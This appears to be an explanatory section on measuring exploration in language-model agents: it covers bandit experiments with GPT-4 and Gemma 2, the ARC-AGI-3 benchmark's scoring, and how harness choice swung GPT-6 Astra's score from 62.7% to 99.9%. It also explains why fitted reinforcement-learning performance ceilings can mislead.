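Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested whether language models explore without special training. They described a bandit to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in words, for example as a room with coloured buttons. In each round, the model received the history and chose a button. In the harder of two bandits, one of five buttons paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4.

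The prompts varied in whether they hinted at exploration, whether they listed every round or summarized the results for each button, and whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 runs per combination of model and prompt. Each 100-round run takes 100 queries, and the GPT-4 experiments alone used about 50,000.

In an experiment of this size, rewards cannot separate good agents from bad ones. The table scales median reward so that always pressing a bad button has an expected score of 0 and always pressing the best one has an expected score of 1. Chance alone gives a single run's score a standard deviation of about 0.25.

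| Agent | Median reward | Runs that never press the best button in the last half | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 1,000 |
| UCB (an upper confidence bound method) | 0.55 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 1,000 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 10 |
| GPT-4, most successful prompt | 0.47 | 0% | 10 |

In half of its runs, GPT-4 with the basic prompt never pressed the best button after round 50, even though it earned more reward than UCB. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure and treat it as an early sign that the agent has permanently stopped choosing the best button, as a greedy agent can. They checked this with 20 longer runs of 500 rounds each. More than 60% of these had suffix failures, and the average reward across them was well below that of the standard algorithms.

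Two other GPT-4 configurations had no suffix failures because they pressed all buttons about equally often. They kept exploring but made little use of what they found. The only configuration that avoided both problems combined a hint to explore, a summary of results for each button, and repeated instructions to reason step by step.

The evidence for this success is weaker than the evidence for the failures. Zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. In 40 further runs of 200 rounds, one run (3%) had a suffix failure, compared with five (12%) when the prompt listed the raw history instead of a summary. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also examined individual runs and found that the successful configuration's choices resembled those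 of Thompson sampling.

Testing single decisions did not work as a shorter substitute for the full test. When GPT-3.5 and the standard algorithms were given a ready-made history of 30 rounds and asked for the next choice, the results depended heavily on which algorithm had produced the history. Even UCB looked greedy or exploratory depending on which history it was given.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 steps. When the bandits had ten arms and the models reasoned step by step, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the larger two tried 65%. They rarely tried new arms after the first ten steps. If the untried arms are a random selection, the best arm is among them in 35% of the larger models' runs.

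The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action occurred most often in its context, even when the reward was low. The largest mostly avoided this but remained greedy. To find out whether it lacked the necessary knowledge, Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate its values and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, while 58% of the time it chose the best arm it had already tried.

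The two smaller models were then trained by reinforcement learning on a pool of 512 bandits, which updated their weights to improve how they learn in the context window. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12% more of the arms and had lower regret. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried action during training raised the share of arms it tried from 50% to 70%. When every arm was tried once at the start, the largest model almost matched UCB without this training, so it could use information well once the information was available.

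The experiment also shows that a short horizon can reverse a ranking. With 20 arms, the larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB after 50 steps. UCB spends the first 20 of those steps trying each arm once, and Schmied and colleagues attribute the models' apparent advantage to the short runs.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) studies regret in online learning and repeated games, where payoffs need not follow a fixed distribution. It reports both positive and negative results and explicitly leaves open whether language models are no-regret learners. For cases where they fail, it proposes training on a "regret-loss", which penalizes regret directly and needs no examples of optimal actions. For a model with a single self-attention layer (a basic component of language models), it proves that minimizing this loss can produce follow-the-regularized-leader, a known no-regret algorithm that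 favours actions with good past payoffs but avoids committing fully to any one.

The models in these bandit studies are from 2023 and 2024. Current models may no longer fail in these ways, but rewards and short runs are still misleading for the same reasons.

### ARC-AGI-3

Models from 2026 have taken a harder exploration test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the agent could learn in earlier ones.

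The benchmark scores each level by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions the agent takes and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time human players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even. Later levels count for more, so completing only the first four levels of a five-level game gives at most 66.7%.

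It is less clear how levels that an agent solves faster than the baseline are scored. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give a maximum of 115%, and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that the official scoring program applies the cap after squaring. Either way, the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

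This measure differs from regret because the human baseline includes the actions people used to find out how the game works. An agent that scores 100% therefore learned in about as many actions as the baseline player, and it could still have wasted many of them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that unguided exploration lowers the score sharply because the penalty is quadratic.

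Official tests also stop an agent on a level once it has taken five times as many actions as a human. An agent that would need six times as many gets nothing, even if it would then have played perfectly forever, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent could score zero. However, the games are easier than general environments in one important respect, which is that they have no permanent traps. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that an agent can restart a level after losing by using one action.

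When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because they used different harnesses, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its context. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

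| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run cost about \$19,000, compared with \$26,000 for the 62.7% run. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

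OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness of the time. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

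A policy can use the whole history, but a language model can use only the text its harness gives it. The agent under test is therefore the model together with its memory system, and changing the harness changes the agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how easily people overlook this. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

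The appropriate harness depends on the question. The Standard harness gives every model the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the product. Neither result isolates the model's ability to learn, because a model may have been trained to work with one kind of memory.

The small differences in the table deserve less attention. With 55 games in the set, a score of 62.7% has a standard error of up to 6.5 points as an estimate for similar games, so the increase from 59.3% could easily be due to chance. The 99.9% is the highest of six results that average 98.3%. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which tests other harnesses on the same benchmark, notes that a difference between means does not by itself establish significance.

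Comparing scores over time requires similar care. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the human baseline changed on April 14 from the second-best player to the median, and the cap on level scores rose from 100% to 115%. Fifteen public games also changed that day, so a higher score afterwards may partly reflect easier scoring or different games.

### Fitted performance ceilings

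Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning use "asymptotic performance" in a different sense. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a curve to a model's test performance as training compute increases, and take the level at which the curve flattens as the asymptotic performance. A simple S-shaped curve of this kind is

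$$P(C) = \frac{A}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the compute used so far, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which performance reaches half the ceiling, and $B$ determines how steeply it rises. Such a fit can help developers decide which of two training methods deserves a larger budget. But the ceiling is an extrapolation, and its value depends on the assumed shape.

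Suppose true performance is $1 - 0.8\,C^{-0.1}$, which rises slowly towards 100%. An evaluator measures it at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and fits the S-shaped curve. With $A = 59.6\%$, $C_{\text{mid}} \approx 4$ and $B \approx 0.49$, the curve passes through all three points.

| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True performance | 20.0% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 59.9% | 68.2% | 100% |
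| Fitted curve | 20.0% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 56.0% | 58.4% | 59.6% |

The curve fits the data perfectly, but its ceiling is wrong by 40 points. At ten times the original compute, its prediction is off by only 4 points, which is less than two standard errors on a 500-question test. The error becomes obvious only after another tenfold increase, to a hundred times the original compute.

A researcher can test an extrapolation by fitting the curve to the early part of a run and checking whether it predicts the rest. She can also fit several plausible shapes and report the range of ceilings they predict. If the curves agree about the next tenfold increase in compute but disagree about the limit, the data support a forecast only for that increase.

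A good fit can also mislead about what has reached its limit. Performance may level off because the agent has learned all it can from the training tasks, or because the test can't measure further improvement. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter harness are all close to the 100% maximum, so an agent that needed only half as many actions would score about the same.

Another risk is that an estimated limit may apply only to the memory system the agent was tested with. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the typical effect of more reasoning time as "asymptotic behavior", and with the Standard harness, Astra's gains shrink from 4.5 points between the high and xhigh effort levels to 3.4 between xhigh and max. If each further level added about three quarters as much as the one before, the score would approach 73%. But the same model scored 96.7% with no extra reasoning when the harness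 preserved more of its memory, so an evaluator who took 73% as the model's limit would have been wrong by at least 23 points.
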